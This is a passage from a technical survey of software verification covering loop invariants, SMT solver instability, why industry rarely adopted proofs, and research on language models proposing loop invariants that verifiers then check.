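The query assumes the invariant for i and asserts that it fails for i + 1. Then some position j₀, no greater than i, must hold an element that exceeds the new bound. If j₀ is less than i, this contradicts the old invariant, since the bound never decreases. If j₀ equals i, it contradicts the "if" statement, which ensures that the new bound is at least a[i]. Both cases are impossible, so the invariant still holds after the pass.

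The difficult step for a solver is applying the invariant to j₀, because the invariant covers every integer j and the solver cannot try them all. Verus therefore attaches a pattern to the invariant, in this case a[j]. When a term matching the pattern appears, such as a[j₀], the solver substitutes j₀ for j in the invariant and adds the result to its facts. If no term matches, it never makes the substitution, and the proof can fail even though the query contains everything it needs. A helper assertion sometimes works only because it contains a matching term.

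For the same reason, a programmer learns little from a failed proof attempt. A real counterexample must satisfy the invariant for every j, but the solver has checked only the values that the patterns produced. When it runs out of matches, it usually returns "unknown", whether the program is wrong or the proof lacks one term. Dafny can display candidate counterexamples, but these may describe states that are impossible given facts the solver did not use.

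Patterns can also match too often. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, illustrate this with three statements: f(x+1) > f(x) for every x, f(0) > 0, and f(3) < 0. With the pattern f(x), the term f(0) yields f(1) > f(0), which contains the new term f(1). That yields f(2) > f(1), and then f(3) > f(2), which completes the contradiction. Without the third statement there is no contradiction, and the solver could go on to f(4), f(5) and so on forever. Verifiers therefore limit the length of such chains, as well as the solver's running time. If the length limit is too low, the solver misses proofs, and if it is too high, the solver generates too many useless facts.

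### Proofs that break after an irrelevant edit

A solver such as Z3, which has half a million lines of code, makes many choices about what to try first. Small differences in a query can change those choices, so renaming a variable may turn a proof that took a second into one that never finishes.

In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens. They took 17,043 queries from six finished verification projects and produced variants of each by shuffling the order of its assumptions, renaming its symbols or changing the solver's random seed. Each method gave 60 variants per query, and Z3 had 60 seconds to prove each one. They classed a query as unstable if Z3 proved roughly between 5 and 95 per cent of its variants.

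With the newest version of Z3 in early 2023, 2.6 per cent of the queries were unstable. The worst project was Komodo, security software written in Dafny, where about 100 of 2,054 queries (5 per cent) were unstable. One broken proof is enough to hold up a change, and the developer who made the change may not understand the proof. These projects were finished, and their developers had presumably already repaired the most troublesome proofs, so instability is probably more common during development.

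When Zhou and colleagues raised the time limit to 150 seconds, Z3 solved more of the hard queries, but the share of unstable queries in the two projects they tested stayed about the same. Upgrading Z3 often made stability worse. Between two versions released less than a year apart, 285 queries went from stable to unstable. The team searched through 1,453 changes to Z3's code and traced 192 of the 285 to two changes, each a few lines long. Both affected the order in which Z3 lists the alternatives in an "or" statement, although that order doesn't affect the statement's logical meaning.

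A project's annotations fit a particular solver as well as the program. When Zhou and colleagues converted Komodo's queries for another leading solver, cvc5, cvc5 could prove only about 14 per cent of them.

Instability has several causes, and some are avoidable. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2024), in *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, attribute 78 per cent of it to facts in the query that the proof doesn't need. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, suspect that much of it comes from fixable engineering faults rather than a theoretical limit. They later found an example in how Z3 measured the chains of substitutions. If two chains of different lengths led to the same term, the length Z3 recorded could depend on which chain it explored first, and so could the outcome of the proof. Their correction, included in Z3 from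 version 5.0, cut the switching between "proved" and "unknown" by 94 per cent on a set of persistently unstable queries from the Mariposa study. This strongly supports the conjecture, but only for one kind of instability on a small set of queries.

### Where Dafny users spend their effort

For *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*, Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experienced Dafny users for about an hour each. Eight were software engineers or computer scientists, four were students and two were professors. All had worked on a Dafny project of more than 500 lines, and half had worked on one of at least 10,000 lines, in areas such as cryptography, storage and authorisation. The researchers found them through Dafny's maintainers, personal contacts and referrals, so the sample is weak evidence about people who tried Dafny and gave up. Nobody measured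 how long the work took, but the interviews give a good picture of what it involves.

Some of the effort went into the specification. Participants pieced it together from documentation, tests and existing code, none of which was complete. One described staring at Java code to work out its abstract properties, and called this extremely time-consuming.

The next step was the proof, and one of the professors said that very little in Dafny verifies without one. Participants spent much of their effort on failed attempts, and one described the problem as "Who's wrong, you or Dafny?" In the percentage method, for example, an inexperienced user saw that Dafny couldn't prove the result was non-negative and added an assertion that the factor lay between 0 and 1. This was true and a sensible guess, but the missing fact was about multiplication. All the participants debugged by adding assertions to see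 which ones passed, and one recalled a single point in a proof that needed 50. Proof assistants make this easier in one respect, because they display the facts available at each step, while Dafny's users have to keep track of them in their heads.

Mugnier and colleagues treat making finished proofs robust as a separate phase, which they call proof hardening. Three participants had never encountered a brittle proof, probably because their proofs were simple. Others had serious trouble with them. One team spent a month restructuring its code, and an engineer called it "soul crushing" to redo work that had seemed finished. The participants' main remedy was to rely less on the solver. They split proofs into small lemmas, hid definitions that a proof didn't need, and spelled out steps that Dafny could have found by itself. One wanted Dafny to be "as stupid as possible". In large projects, people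 therefore ended up writing some of the detail that automation was supposed to save them from writing.

Proof did not replace testing either. One team ran its verified code alongside the old production system for months and found seven or eight differences, even after extensive testing with random inputs. But participants did not review each other's proofs for correctness, since the machine had checked them. De Millo and colleagues had predicted that nobody would read such proofs, and these users saw not having to read them as an advantage. Several also said that a finished proof let them try optimisations they would otherwise have thought too risky.

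### Programs that search for invariants

Long before language models, researchers tried to automate the search for loop invariants. The search is undecidable because an algorithm that always either found a sufficient invariant or correctly reported that none existed would also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. Any program can be run by a loop that carries it out one step at a time and ends when the program halts. If the loop's postcondition is "false", a sufficient invariant exists exactly when the program never halts. If the program halts, no invariant is sufficient, since the loop ends and "false" is not true. If it never halts, the statement that the current state is one the program actually reaches is a sufficient invariant.

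Practical methods get around this result by not handling every loop. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, considers only invariants of a chosen form, such as a range for each variable. In the summation loop, i starts in the range 0 to 0. After one pass the range is 0 to 1, then 0 to 2, and it would keep growing. The analysis widens the range to "0 or more" and confirms that another pass doesn't change it. It finds s ≥ 0 in the same way, and a version that relates pairs of variables can find i ≤ n. Neither version can find 2s = i(i−1), because no range or linear inequality expresses it. But ranges are often enough to rule out overflows and divisions by zero. In 2003 Astrée, a tool that the Cousots developed with colleagues, proved that 132,000 lines of Airbus flight-control code had no such run-time errors.

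Solving for a template can produce the missing equation. The user supplies a shape with unknown coefficients, say a·s + b·i² + c·i + d = 0, and the conditions on an invariant become equations for the coefficients:

- On entry s and i are both 0, so d = 0.
- One pass replaces s by s + i and i by i + 1, which adds (a + 2b)·i + (b + c) to the left-hand side. To keep the equation true for every i, a + 2b and b + c must both be 0.

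Taking b = 1 gives a = −2 and c = −1, and the template becomes i² − i − 2s = 0, which is 2s = i(i−1). Once the template is fixed, this involves no guessing, but someone has to choose a template that contains the answer. Larger templates also have more unknowns, and inequalities make the equations much harder to solve.

Daikon, which Michael Ernst and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, infers invariants from runs of the program instead. It records the values of variables and reports every statement that fits one of a fixed list of forms and was never false in those runs. This works even on code too complicated to analyse, but the results are established only for the recorded runs, so a false invariant such as s ≤ i can survive. A verifier can remove such mistakes, as the Houdini algorithm does with its own candidates, but it cannot supply a form missing from Daikon's list.

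Code2Inv, which Xujie Si and colleagues published in 2018, replaced the fixed list with a neural network. The network took a graph of the program as input and built an invariant piece by piece from a grammar. A solver checked each attempt, and the network learned from the counterexamples by trial and error. It could find combinations of conditions that nobody had listed in advance, but it had to repeat much of this learning for each program. Its 133 test programs were short C loops over integers. Its grammar could not express an invariant that begins "for all j", like the one for the array loop.

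## Why most software teams did without proofs (up to 2025)

Evidence up to 2025 suggests that proofs stayed rare for several reasons besides tedious annotations: scarce expertise, requirements that nobody can state precisely, code that keeps changing, languages without a mathematical definition, poor tools, and customers who would rather put up with bugs. If annotations were the main obstacle, people who verify software should complain about them more than anything else, and tools that need few annotations should have caught on. The evidence doesn't support either prediction very well.

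### What people who write proofs complain about

For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who use proof assistants or annotation-based verifiers. Fourteen were students, mostly doctoral, 13 were senior researchers, and only three called themselves software developers or proof engineers. Seventeen had helped to build tools they used, but 27 of the interviews covered projects at a company or with one. The researchers excluded one interview because the participant had too little experience, leaving 29.

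| Topic | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Verification takes a lot of expertise | 19 |
| Automated verifiers are slow | 16 |
| Results are hard to explain to non-experts | 15 |
| Tools are immature | 13 |
| Doing the proof itself is among the hardest parts | 12 |
| Proofs are hard to maintain when code changes | 12 |
| Verification needs well-defined requirements | 11 |
| The cost often exceeds the benefit | 10 |
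| Loop invariants are a particular difficulty | 2 |

The counts show only who brought up a topic, not how much time it took, so the last row is weaker evidence against the tedium explanation than it looks. People who write invariants every week may not think to mention them. Brugger and colleagues do list the effort of writing specifications and annotations among their five main barriers. They were surprised that in some projects the specification delayed people more than the proof did.

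Some complaints about proofs concerned the skill they required rather than their volume. Interviewees had to decide how to structure a proof and which facts to hide from the solver. One said that just knowing where to split a proof took expertise. Nine said that verification requires a different way of thinking from ordinary programming. Roderick Chapman is more optimistic in *Going Large with Formal Methods on iFACTS*, a talk about an air traffic control system, where he says that even customers can learn to read and write formal notation. But reading a specification takes less skill than finding out why a solver has rejected a proof.

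Everyone in this study had already taken up verification. Teams that never tried it may have had quite different reasons.

### Tools that need few annotations or none

Altran UK, an engineering firm formerly called Praxis, sold verified software for more than twenty years. It worked mainly in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada that leaves out features that make proofs difficult and adds contracts for a verifier to check. Chapman (2015), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 16*, reports that the tools proved 98.8 per cent of the 152,927 verification conditions for one body of SPARK code without lemmas from the user. Another 1,701 needed lemmas, and people reviewed the last 200 by hand.

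Someone still had to write the contracts, and the properties proved were often modest. According to *Practical application of SPARK* (Matthews, 2018), Altran aimed by default to prove the absence of run-time errors, such as overflows and divisions by zero, and reserved proofs of full functional correctness for the most critical code. This approach still produced useful proofs without most of the labour that seL4 required.

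Altran tested how much work formal methods take by rebuilding part of Tokeneer, a system that uses smart cards and fingerprints to control entry to a secure area. The US National Security Agency paid for the project. *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods* (Barnes, 2011) reports that three people working part-time needed 260 person-days for 9,939 lines of core code, including the specification, design, proofs and tests. That is 38 lines per person-day, while the seL4 team averaged fewer than two, counting only the work on the proof. In the coding phase, the team produced the core slightly faster than the supporting software, which it wrote without formal methods. Altran released the whole project in 2008, and by 2011 outsiders had found five defects in the core.

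Comparing Tokeneer with seL4 makes Tokeneer look better than it should, because its team proved only some security properties and the absence of run-time errors. Thomas (2016), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 44, Issue 32*, says the agency had never seen higher productivity on any project, but adds that this was "an exceptional team".

Altran was confident enough in its methods to offer warranties. Matthews says they typically ran for three to five years and covered repairs to the software, but not the customer's other losses. In more than twenty years, customers made three claims, one of them for a cosmetic fault. Thomas (2017) points out in *Bursting the anti formal methods bubble* that a warranty can also bring in business, because customers who value it will give the same supplier all their later changes. Yet as far as Altran knew in 2018, nobody else offered one for custom-built software.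 Hillel Wayne, a consultant who teaches specification languages, calls languages like SPARK "pretty niche" in his history *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*

Model checkers help show whether the work of writing proofs was what put teams off, because their users write no proofs. The user describes a system's design, and the tool tries every state the design can reach. If it finds a bad one, it shows the steps that lead there. Engineers at Amazon Web Services described their designs in a language called TLA+ and found bugs that took 35 steps to reproduce. Even so, Wayne suggests that there are very few TLA+ experts. He considers verifying code a technical problem but verifying designs a social one. Programmers distrust design descriptions because nothing forces the code to match them, and they believe that their diagrams and tests are already good enough.

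Users of such tools can be quite happy with them. In *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry*, Chiari, Camilli and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven users of Dezyne, a language for embedded software with a built-in model checker, at companies including ASML, Philips and Thermo Fisher. The users reported little disruption outside the design phase, and four of the seven found that the method scaled well. When a component was too big to check, they split it. All seven said that formal methods shortened the time to market. Critics often say the opposite, that formal methods disrupt a company's work, can't handle large systems and delay products. The users did find the language hard to learn and awkward for complex algorithms.

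The maker of Dezyne chose the candidates for the interviews, and one of the study's authors works there, so disappointed users were unlikely to be interviewed. The results are also limited evidence about annotation-based verifiers, since Dezyne users don't have to write proofs. But the results do make it harder to blame low adoption on disruption or scale alone.

### What clients would pay for

Galois is an American company that does formal verification for clients. In *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, one of its researchers looks back on years of sales calls, most of which led to no project. The researcher argues that the clients were mostly rational, because a proof would have cost them more than it was worth.

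One problem was that clients had little use for definitions and lemmas until the team proved the main theorem. With testing, a client can find a few bugs for a little money and a few more for slightly more money. For the budgets that clients proposed, Galois could sometimes offer only a few definitions. When it suggested four times as much time and eight times as much money, most clients didn't call back.

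Many clients also didn't want what a proof provides. They had already accounted for the cost of bugs and security flaws, and so had even companies whose products fly or drive. One manufacturer of high-assurance systems thought its product was already more reliable than its competitors', and reliability didn't win or lose it any sales. Compliance testing did trouble the company, because its engineers had to write millions of tests, largely by hand, and it couldn't sell the product without them.

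Clients who wanted fewer bugs usually had something cheaper to try first, such as code review or a decent set of tests. Wayne cites Cleanroom, a method that relies on careful documentation and review rather than proofs. Done properly, it leaves fewer than one bug per thousand lines, and teams deliver as quickly as others or faster. Tokeneer had a similar defect rate, with five in nearly 10,000 lines. Most software also doesn't need to be completely correct. Wayne argues that going from 99 to 100 per cent correct costs much more than going from 90 to 99, and that the time is often better spent on making the program easier to use.

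This reasoning counts only the costs that the developer pays. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025), in *Software is infrastructure*, argue that forty years of expensive software failures justify using formal verification. But those who would have to pay for the proofs often don't suffer the failures. According to *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (2025), American law doesn't make vendors liable for losses from faulty software, so the harm falls on users. Matthews describes a similar gap in Britain and Europe, where product law did not count software by itself as a product. Free software has no vendor at all. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of the encryption library OpenSSL, whose users would all benefit from a proof, though its maintainers would bear most of the cost.

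### Agreeing on what to prove

Altran's warranties worked only if both sides had agreed on a specification. Tokeneer's specification was 100 pages of formal notation. Many teams can't write such a document because they don't know exactly what they want. Wayne's example is a program that distinguishes parks from birds. One can show a person pictures of each, but the difference is hard to express in logic. CompCert had the advantage that a compiler's goal is easy to state.

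Wayne doesn't accept this as a reason to skip proofs entirely. Even a customer with vague requirements doesn't want crashes or security holes, and a team can specify that the software must have neither while the other requirements are still changing. Altran's default goal followed much the same reasoning.

When a full specification exists, the client may not understand it. Galois proved properties of AWS LibCrypto, a cryptography library, and wrote a page of 30 or 40 caveats about what the proofs meant. Such caveats tend to get lost as engineers explain the result to managers, who explain it to the publicity department. The publicity department announces that the system has no bugs, and the client is angry when someone finds a bug a few months later that the proofs never covered.

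Small differences between theorems can also greatly change the price of a proof. Galois first proved its main results about LibCrypto for a fixed set of key sizes, then for keys of any size. The two versions looked almost the same, but the second took nearly as much work as the first. Clients therefore had to choose between statements they could barely tell apart, and Galois had trouble predicting what each would cost.

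### Changing code, undefined languages and opaque tools

Twelve of Brugger's interviewees brought up proof maintenance, which the researchers consider a neglected problem. An edit may require new invariants, and eight interviewees had also seen proofs break for no good reason, which is consistent with the Mariposa experiments. Interviewees generally advised verifying code that has stopped changing. This conflicts with other advice from the interviews to start verification early so that the code is easier to prove. A change to an unverified library can also make a proof's assumptions about it false, and the proof will still pass.

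Some languages make even short proofs difficult. In Wayne's example, a program sets a variable *a* to true, passes it to a function and then asserts that it is still true. The assertion can fail if the function changes *a*, if other code running at the same time changes it, or if a second name refers to the same memory. A proof has to rule out every such failure that the language allows.

Proving a program correct requires a mathematical definition of what its programming language allows. COBOL, which banks and governments still use, has many dialects because each vendor added its own extensions. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that researchers in the 1990s tried to define COBOL and said that their work applied to only 40 per cent of the language. The essay also says that researchers lack good methods even for stating what many concurrent programs should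 do, and that this is why the multicore version of seL4 remained unverified.

The quality of the tools is more disputed. In *Formal Methods From Academia to Practice*, Huisman, Gurov and Malkis consider the tools already good and think the main obstacles are human. In Altran's experience, a good research tool still needs a lot of work before engineers can use it. Barnes and Wallenburg (2018) list some of this work, including making interfaces friendlier, filling gaps in the theory, and providing training.

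Brugger's interviewees had mixed feelings about automation. Ten wanted more of it, but nine described automated verifiers as black boxes, and eight wanted to see more of what the tool was doing. These wishes are compatible, since automation saves work only until it fails, and then users need to see what went wrong. One interviewee had seen a solver so overloaded with facts that it could no longer prove that one plus one is two.

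### Who did buy proofs

ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Methods in Industry*, survey the industries that adopted formal methods anyway. In most of them a proof either replaced some other expense or prevented a failure that the company itself would have had to pay for.

Makers of aircraft software have to pay for extensive checking whether or not they use proofs. A supplement to DO-178C, their certification standard, lets formal verification replace some required tests, so a proof can save money. Gernot (2020) noted on the seL4 mailing list that Airbus had been a pioneer of such methods for at least 30 years. The European standard for railway software also recognises formal methods. But regulation alone did not make proofs common. The National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) found that developers of dependable systems mostly used the same basic methods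 as other developers, with more reviews, paperwork and tests.

Chipmakers cannot easily repair a product after selling it. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor was found to give wrong answers to some divisions because entries were missing from a table on the chip. Replacements cost the company $475 million, and both Intel and its rival AMD later proved arithmetic circuits correct. Circuits also suit automatic checking because they have a fixed number of bits. Some of the earlier work had needed a subsidy. According to *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, NASA helped pay for proofs about a processor that Rockwell Collins made for aircraft.

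Cryptographic code is short and changes rarely, and published standards define what it should compute. One flaw can expose everyone who uses it. Galois verified LibCrypto after it had already been through years of audits. The researcher calls such projects "gold plating", affordable only for a few critical components at very careful organisations. Even in this field, a proof didn't guarantee that people would use the code. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified program for secure internet connections, but applications written for OpenSSL would have needed rewriting to use it.

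Cloud companies run their own software, so they bear much of the loss when it fails. One proof can also protect a service with many customers. These companies benefit from faster code too, and proofs made engineers at AWS, like the Dafny users, willing to try bolder optimisations.

### What would have to become cheap

Automated annotation would reduce the labour of writing proofs and some of the need for expertise, because fewer people would have to know why a solver needs a particular assertion. If repairs after an edit were also cheap and quick, teams could verify code that still changes every week. Users would mind an opaque solver less if another program dealt with it. Clients like those of Galois might get their main theorem proved while paying only for the definitions.

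Teams without a specification need easier ways to find out what people want and to check that a formal statement expresses it. Verifying COBOL programs requires precise definitions of the language's dialects, or an easy and trustworthy way to translate old programs into a language that is already precisely defined. Many projects could use either one. Verifying concurrent programs may require new theory as well as more labour.

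A lower price for verification tools would not fix low demand, because it only attracts developers who want verification. The Galois researcher says that for many developers the value of fewer bugs is "basically zero", so any price is too high. These developers would need a reason to care about bugs, such as legal liability, customers who insist on a warranty, or attackers who find flaws more quickly.

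## Language models propose loop invariants (2023–2026)

Researchers who hoped to reduce the work of proving software correct with language models began with loop invariants. Earlier tools either could find only invariants of a form chosen in advance or had to repeat much of their learning for every program. A language model trained on a great deal of code and mathematics can suggest an invariant for a loop it has never seen. Many of the suggestions are wrong, but a sound verifier rejects them, so they only waste time.

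### Guess and check

The usual method is guess-and-check, in which a script passes messages between a model and a verifier:

1. **Prompt.** The script sends the model the program, including the postcondition to prove, and asks for loop invariants.
2. **Guess.** The model returns a list of candidates, and the script inserts them into the code.
3. **Check.** The verifier tries to prove entry, preservation and exit.
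4. **Feedback.** If a check fails, the script sends the model the error message, sometimes with a counterexample.
5. **Next attempt.** The model revises its list and the script goes back to step 3, until the proof succeeds or the budget runs out.

The advice in step 4 depends on which check failed. *BALI* (Wang, Wang and Cheng, 2026) describes how this works in Clause2Inv, a 2025 system. If the entry check fails, the script prompts the model for statements that fit the starting state better. If the preservation check fails, it adds the solver's counterexample to the next prompt, and if the exit check fails, it prompts for stronger statements.

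Kamath, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification*, give an example in which one round of feedback was enough. The variable y has no starting value here:

```
x := 1;
while x <= 10 {
    y := 10 - x;
    x := x + 1;
}
assert y < 10;
```

The model proposed y = 10 − (x − 1) and y < 10. Both are true after every pass, but they can be false on entry, when y could have any value. After the error message, the model put "x = 1 or" in front of each, which makes both true on entry because x is 1. When the loop ends, x is more than 10, so x = 1 is false and y < 10 must be true.

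### The Houdini algorithm

A model's list often mixes correct statements with wrong ones. The Houdini algorithm removes the wrong ones without asking the model again. Flanagan and Leino (2000), in *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java*, built it because programmers were reluctant to write annotations, which in their experience was the major obstacle to the adoption of ESC/Java. They reported that annotating existing code went at a few hundred lines an hour at best. This is some of the most direct evidence for the tedium explanation, though ESC/Java was a bug finder that needed only light annotations.

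Flanagan and Leino generated candidates from fixed patterns. For each integer field, for example, Houdini tried all six comparison signs against other fields and against constants such as −1, 0 and 1. In one 11,000-line program, the annotations that survived cut ESC/Java's warnings from 1,250 to 545. With a language model, only the source of the candidates changes. For a single loop, the algorithm is:

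```
repeat
    assume all current candidates and the loop's condition
    check each candidate on entry and after one pass
    delete every candidate that fails either check
until a round deletes nothing
check whether the remaining candidates prove the postcondition
```

Suppose a model proposes five invariants for the summation loop, which starts with s = 0 and i = 0 and has the precondition n ≥ 0. The first round goes as follows:

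| Candidate | On entry | After one pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| s ≥ 0 | true | true | kept |
| s = i(i−1)/2 | true | true | kept |
| i ≤ n | true | true | kept |
| i < n | false for n = 0 | false starting from n = 1, i = 0, s = 0 | deleted |
| s ≤ n | true | false starting from n = 4, i = 3, s = 3 | deleted |

The second round has to check the remaining three candidates again, because the first round assumed the two that have since been deleted. The equation and i ≤ n pass, as they did in the original proof. The candidate s ≥ 0 also passes, because the equation makes the new s equal to i(i+1)/2, which is never negative for a whole number i. No more candidates need deleting, and the equation and i ≤ n together prove the postcondition. The proof doesn't need s ≥ 0, but keeping it does no harm.

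Every round except the last deletes at least one candidate, so k candidates need at most k + 1 rounds. Five candidates need at most six rounds, while trying every subset could take 32.

Deleting one candidate can cause Houdini to delete another. If the list had been only s ≥ 0 and i ≥ 1, the first round would have deleted i ≥ 1, which is false on entry. It would have kept s ≥ 0, because adding an i of at least 1 cannot make s negative. In the second round, Houdini could no longer assume i ≥ 1, and the loop body would make s negative from the state s = 0, i = −1, n = 5. Houdini would then delete s ≥ 0, even though it is true in every run, because no remaining candidate makes it inductive.

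Houdini never deletes a candidate that belongs to an inductive group, provided its solver can prove every true condition. If all members of such a group hold before a pass through the loop, they all hold after it, and assuming other candidates as well cannot create a counterexample. The algorithm therefore ends with the largest inductive subset of its candidates. Real solvers sometimes fail to prove a true condition, and Houdini may then delete a good candidate.

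Houdini also joins its candidates only with "and". If the proof needs "x = 1 or y < 10", listing "x = 1" and "y < 10" as separate candidates won't help.

### The first systems

Kexin Pei and colleagues made the first systematic test of language models on this task in *Can Large Language Models Reason about Program Invariants?* (2023). They trained a model on invariants from Daikon, which infers them from test runs, and scored the model's answers against Daikon's. Wei, Sun and colleagues point out in *Quokka* (2025) that Daikon's invariants can be false and that a comparison can reject a correct answer written differently, such as a ≥ 1 instead of a > 0. The scoring also didn't test whether an invariant was strong enough to prove anything.

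In *Lemur* (2023), a language model suggests steps in a proof, and an automated reasoner must validate each one before the system relies on it. If the reasoner can't prove a suggested invariant, the invariant becomes a new goal, and the model can suggest further invariants to help prove it. The system can also backtrack and repair a bad suggestion.

Kamath and colleagues combined the model GPT-4 with Frama-C and Houdini in a system called Loopy. Their main test was 469 C programs, each with one loop and no arrays. They allowed 15 replies per program and added one technique at a time:

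- With a bare request for invariants, GPT-4 solved 237.
- A longer prompt explained what an invariant is and suggested, for example, bounding every variable. This raised the total to 293.
- Pooling the statements from all 15 replies and running Houdini on them raised it to 383.
- Using seven of the 15 replies for repairs raised it to 398.

Houdini helped so much because the model was better at producing parts of an invariant than the whole. One program needed x < n in two cases, when an input was zero and when it wasn't. Some replies covered the first case and others covered the second, but none covered both.

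Loopy still did worse on these programs than Ultimate Automizer, a conventional verifier that finds its own invariants. It did much better on arrays:

| Task | Programs | GPT-4, bare request | Loopy | Ultimate | Loopy or Ultimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops without arrays | 469 | 237 | 398 | 430 | 461 |
| Loops with arrays | 169 | 60 | 127 | 12 | 128 |
| Proving that a loop ends | 281 | 49 | 181 | 236 | 255 |

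The array result is the most impressive, but it probably overstates Loopy's ability somewhat, because the team wrote extra instructions for arrays after studying failures on the same programs. Those instructions raised the total from 102 to 127. Loopy was also much slower than Ultimate, taking 186 seconds per program against 23 in a sample of 50.

Loopy failed on 71 array-free programs. For ten of them, Frama-C couldn't complete the proof even when given a sufficient invariant. For 44 of the other 61, the invariant needed an "or", typically because the loop behaves differently in different phases. *BALI* addresses this by having the model find an invariant for each branch of the code and then joining them. Wang and colleagues call their early results promising but give no figures.

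### Does the invariant save any time?

A true invariant may not help a verifier. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the task is to prove that a variable x never ends up as 700. The invariant x > 0 is true but doesn't rule out 700. A useful invariant is that x always leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, which rules out 700 because 700 is a multiple of 7.

Their system, Quokka, therefore measures whether a proposal makes Ultimate faster. It runs two queries at the same time. One checks whether the proposed statement always holds, and the other checks whether the postcondition holds when Ultimate assumes the statement. If both hold, the proof is complete. If the second query finds a violation, the program is wrong whether or not the proposal was true, because an assumption can only rule out runs. Ultimate can add its own invariants in both queries, so a proposal has to be true but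 doesn't have to be inductive.

Wei and colleagues tried nine models on 866 programs from SV-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, with 710 proposals that Ultimate could verify. With a limit of 60 seconds per program, its proposals helped Ultimate solve 21 programs that it couldn't solve alone in that time. With a limit of 500 seconds, the number fell to one. Taking the best of eight proposals raised these figures only to 25 and three.

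On these programs, the model mostly saved time on proofs that Ultimate would have found anyway. But Ultimate regularly wins medals at SV-COMP, so it is hard to beat here. Quokka also solved 24 programs from a *Lemur* project set, chosen because Ultimate could not prove any of its programs within ten minutes, so the model's proposals did make new proofs possible there.

Most of the unhelpful proposals led to timeouts, and Wei and colleagues read 50 of the proposals that did. Only seven were false. In 23 cases the model repeated the postcondition, exactly or nearly, and in nine it offered something trivial, such as a simple bound. Five were strong invariants, but Ultimate still timed out. In the last six, the model's invariant was correct but the postcondition was false.

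Wei and colleagues also argue that better models have made elaborate designs like those of Loopy and Lemur unnecessary. When they ran Lemur with GPT-5.2, it solved 13 extra programs in 60 seconds, while Quokka solved 25 with eight proposals. The gap was smaller on Lemur's own set, where Lemur solved 20.

### Repairing a wrong guess

People usually find invariants by correcting failed ones, as in the summation example. Early models were poor at this. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025) compared how well two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Mistral-large, generated invariants and corrected failed ones on 210 problems. The figures here are for GPT-4o, which did better.

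| What GPT-4o received | Success |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40% of problems |
| Instructions | 49% of problems |
| Two similar problems with solutions | 76% of problems |
| Instructions and similar problems | 78% of problems |
| A wrong invariant and the error message | 6% of invariants repaired |
| The same, with the counterexample's values | 16% of invariants repaired |

The gap between 78 and 16 per cent exaggerates the difference. For the first four rows, the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of 50 attempts worked, while the last two rows show the share of individual wrong invariants that the model fixed. The 78 per cent also excludes more than half of the prompts, which were too long for the model. The "similar" problems could be very similar; in one published pair, only half of the postcondition differs. Still, 16 per cent is low, and some of those repairs only removed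 a stray word that had stopped the checker from parsing the invariant.

A counterexample shows that an invariant fails, but it doesn't identify the error in the model's reasoning about the program. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents LORIS, a system that looks for that error directly. When a check fails, LORIS asks the model to prove the failed condition in numbered steps of ordinary prose. A second session with the same model translates each step into a small logical implication, and an SMT solver tests each one.

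In their example, a counter j runs from 1 to m, and each pass adds 1 to a variable a or subtracts 1 from it. The task is to show that a ends up between −m and m. The model correctly proposed that a always lies between −(j−1) and j−1, but it left out the bound j ≤ m + 1, as Turing's table of assertions had left out r ≤ n. When the researchers told it only that its invariants were too weak, it proposed the postcondition as an invariant, but the postcondition isn't inductive. LORIS instead found the faulty step in the model's proof, "j > m, so j = m + 1", which the solver rejected. After being told which step was wrong, the model added the missing bound.

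With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 C programs at least once in five runs, and 93 per cent of all runs succeeded. Clause2Inv solved 409 with the same model. About 41 per cent of LORIS's successful runs needed feedback, and it never solved 140 of the programs on the first attempt. A successful proof cost about four cents. LORIS did much better than the system of Akhond and colleagues, but it used a newer model and could try several rounds of repair.

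The translation into logic is unreliable. Li and colleagues checked 108 translated steps by hand and found 18 wrong. A bad translation can mislead the model, but it can't produce a false proof, since Frama-C still checks the final invariants. LORIS also can't correct an error about how the whole program behaves. In one failure, the model treated a branch that flips the sign of y as reachable, though it can never run, and kept revising its invariants to cover negative values of y.

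*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning* (King, Koutavas and Kovács, 2025) presents NeuroInv, a system in which the model follows Hoare's backward method from the start. It begins with the postcondition and works towards the first line. For code without loops, the model calculates the weakest precondition, which is the least that must be true beforehand to guarantee a given result. For a loop, it proposes an invariant, which then serves as the postcondition of the code before the loop. This suits programs with several loops in a row, where each invariant has to support the next loop's proof.

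The model does these calculations itself, and OpenJML, a verifier for Java, checks only the finished result. On 150 short Java programs, asking the model directly for an invariant succeeded 66 per cent of the time. Backward reasoning raised this to 85 per cent, and repairs based on OpenJML's counterexamples raised it to 99.5 per cent. Without these repairs, the model always failed on five programs, each time because its invariant was false when the loop began. The model worked backwards, so it checked this condition last and could not go back and revise the invariant.

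*LimICE* (2026) has the model propose one piece of the invariant at a time, guided by the solver's counterexamples. If the model gets stuck, an older learning method takes over.

### Training small models

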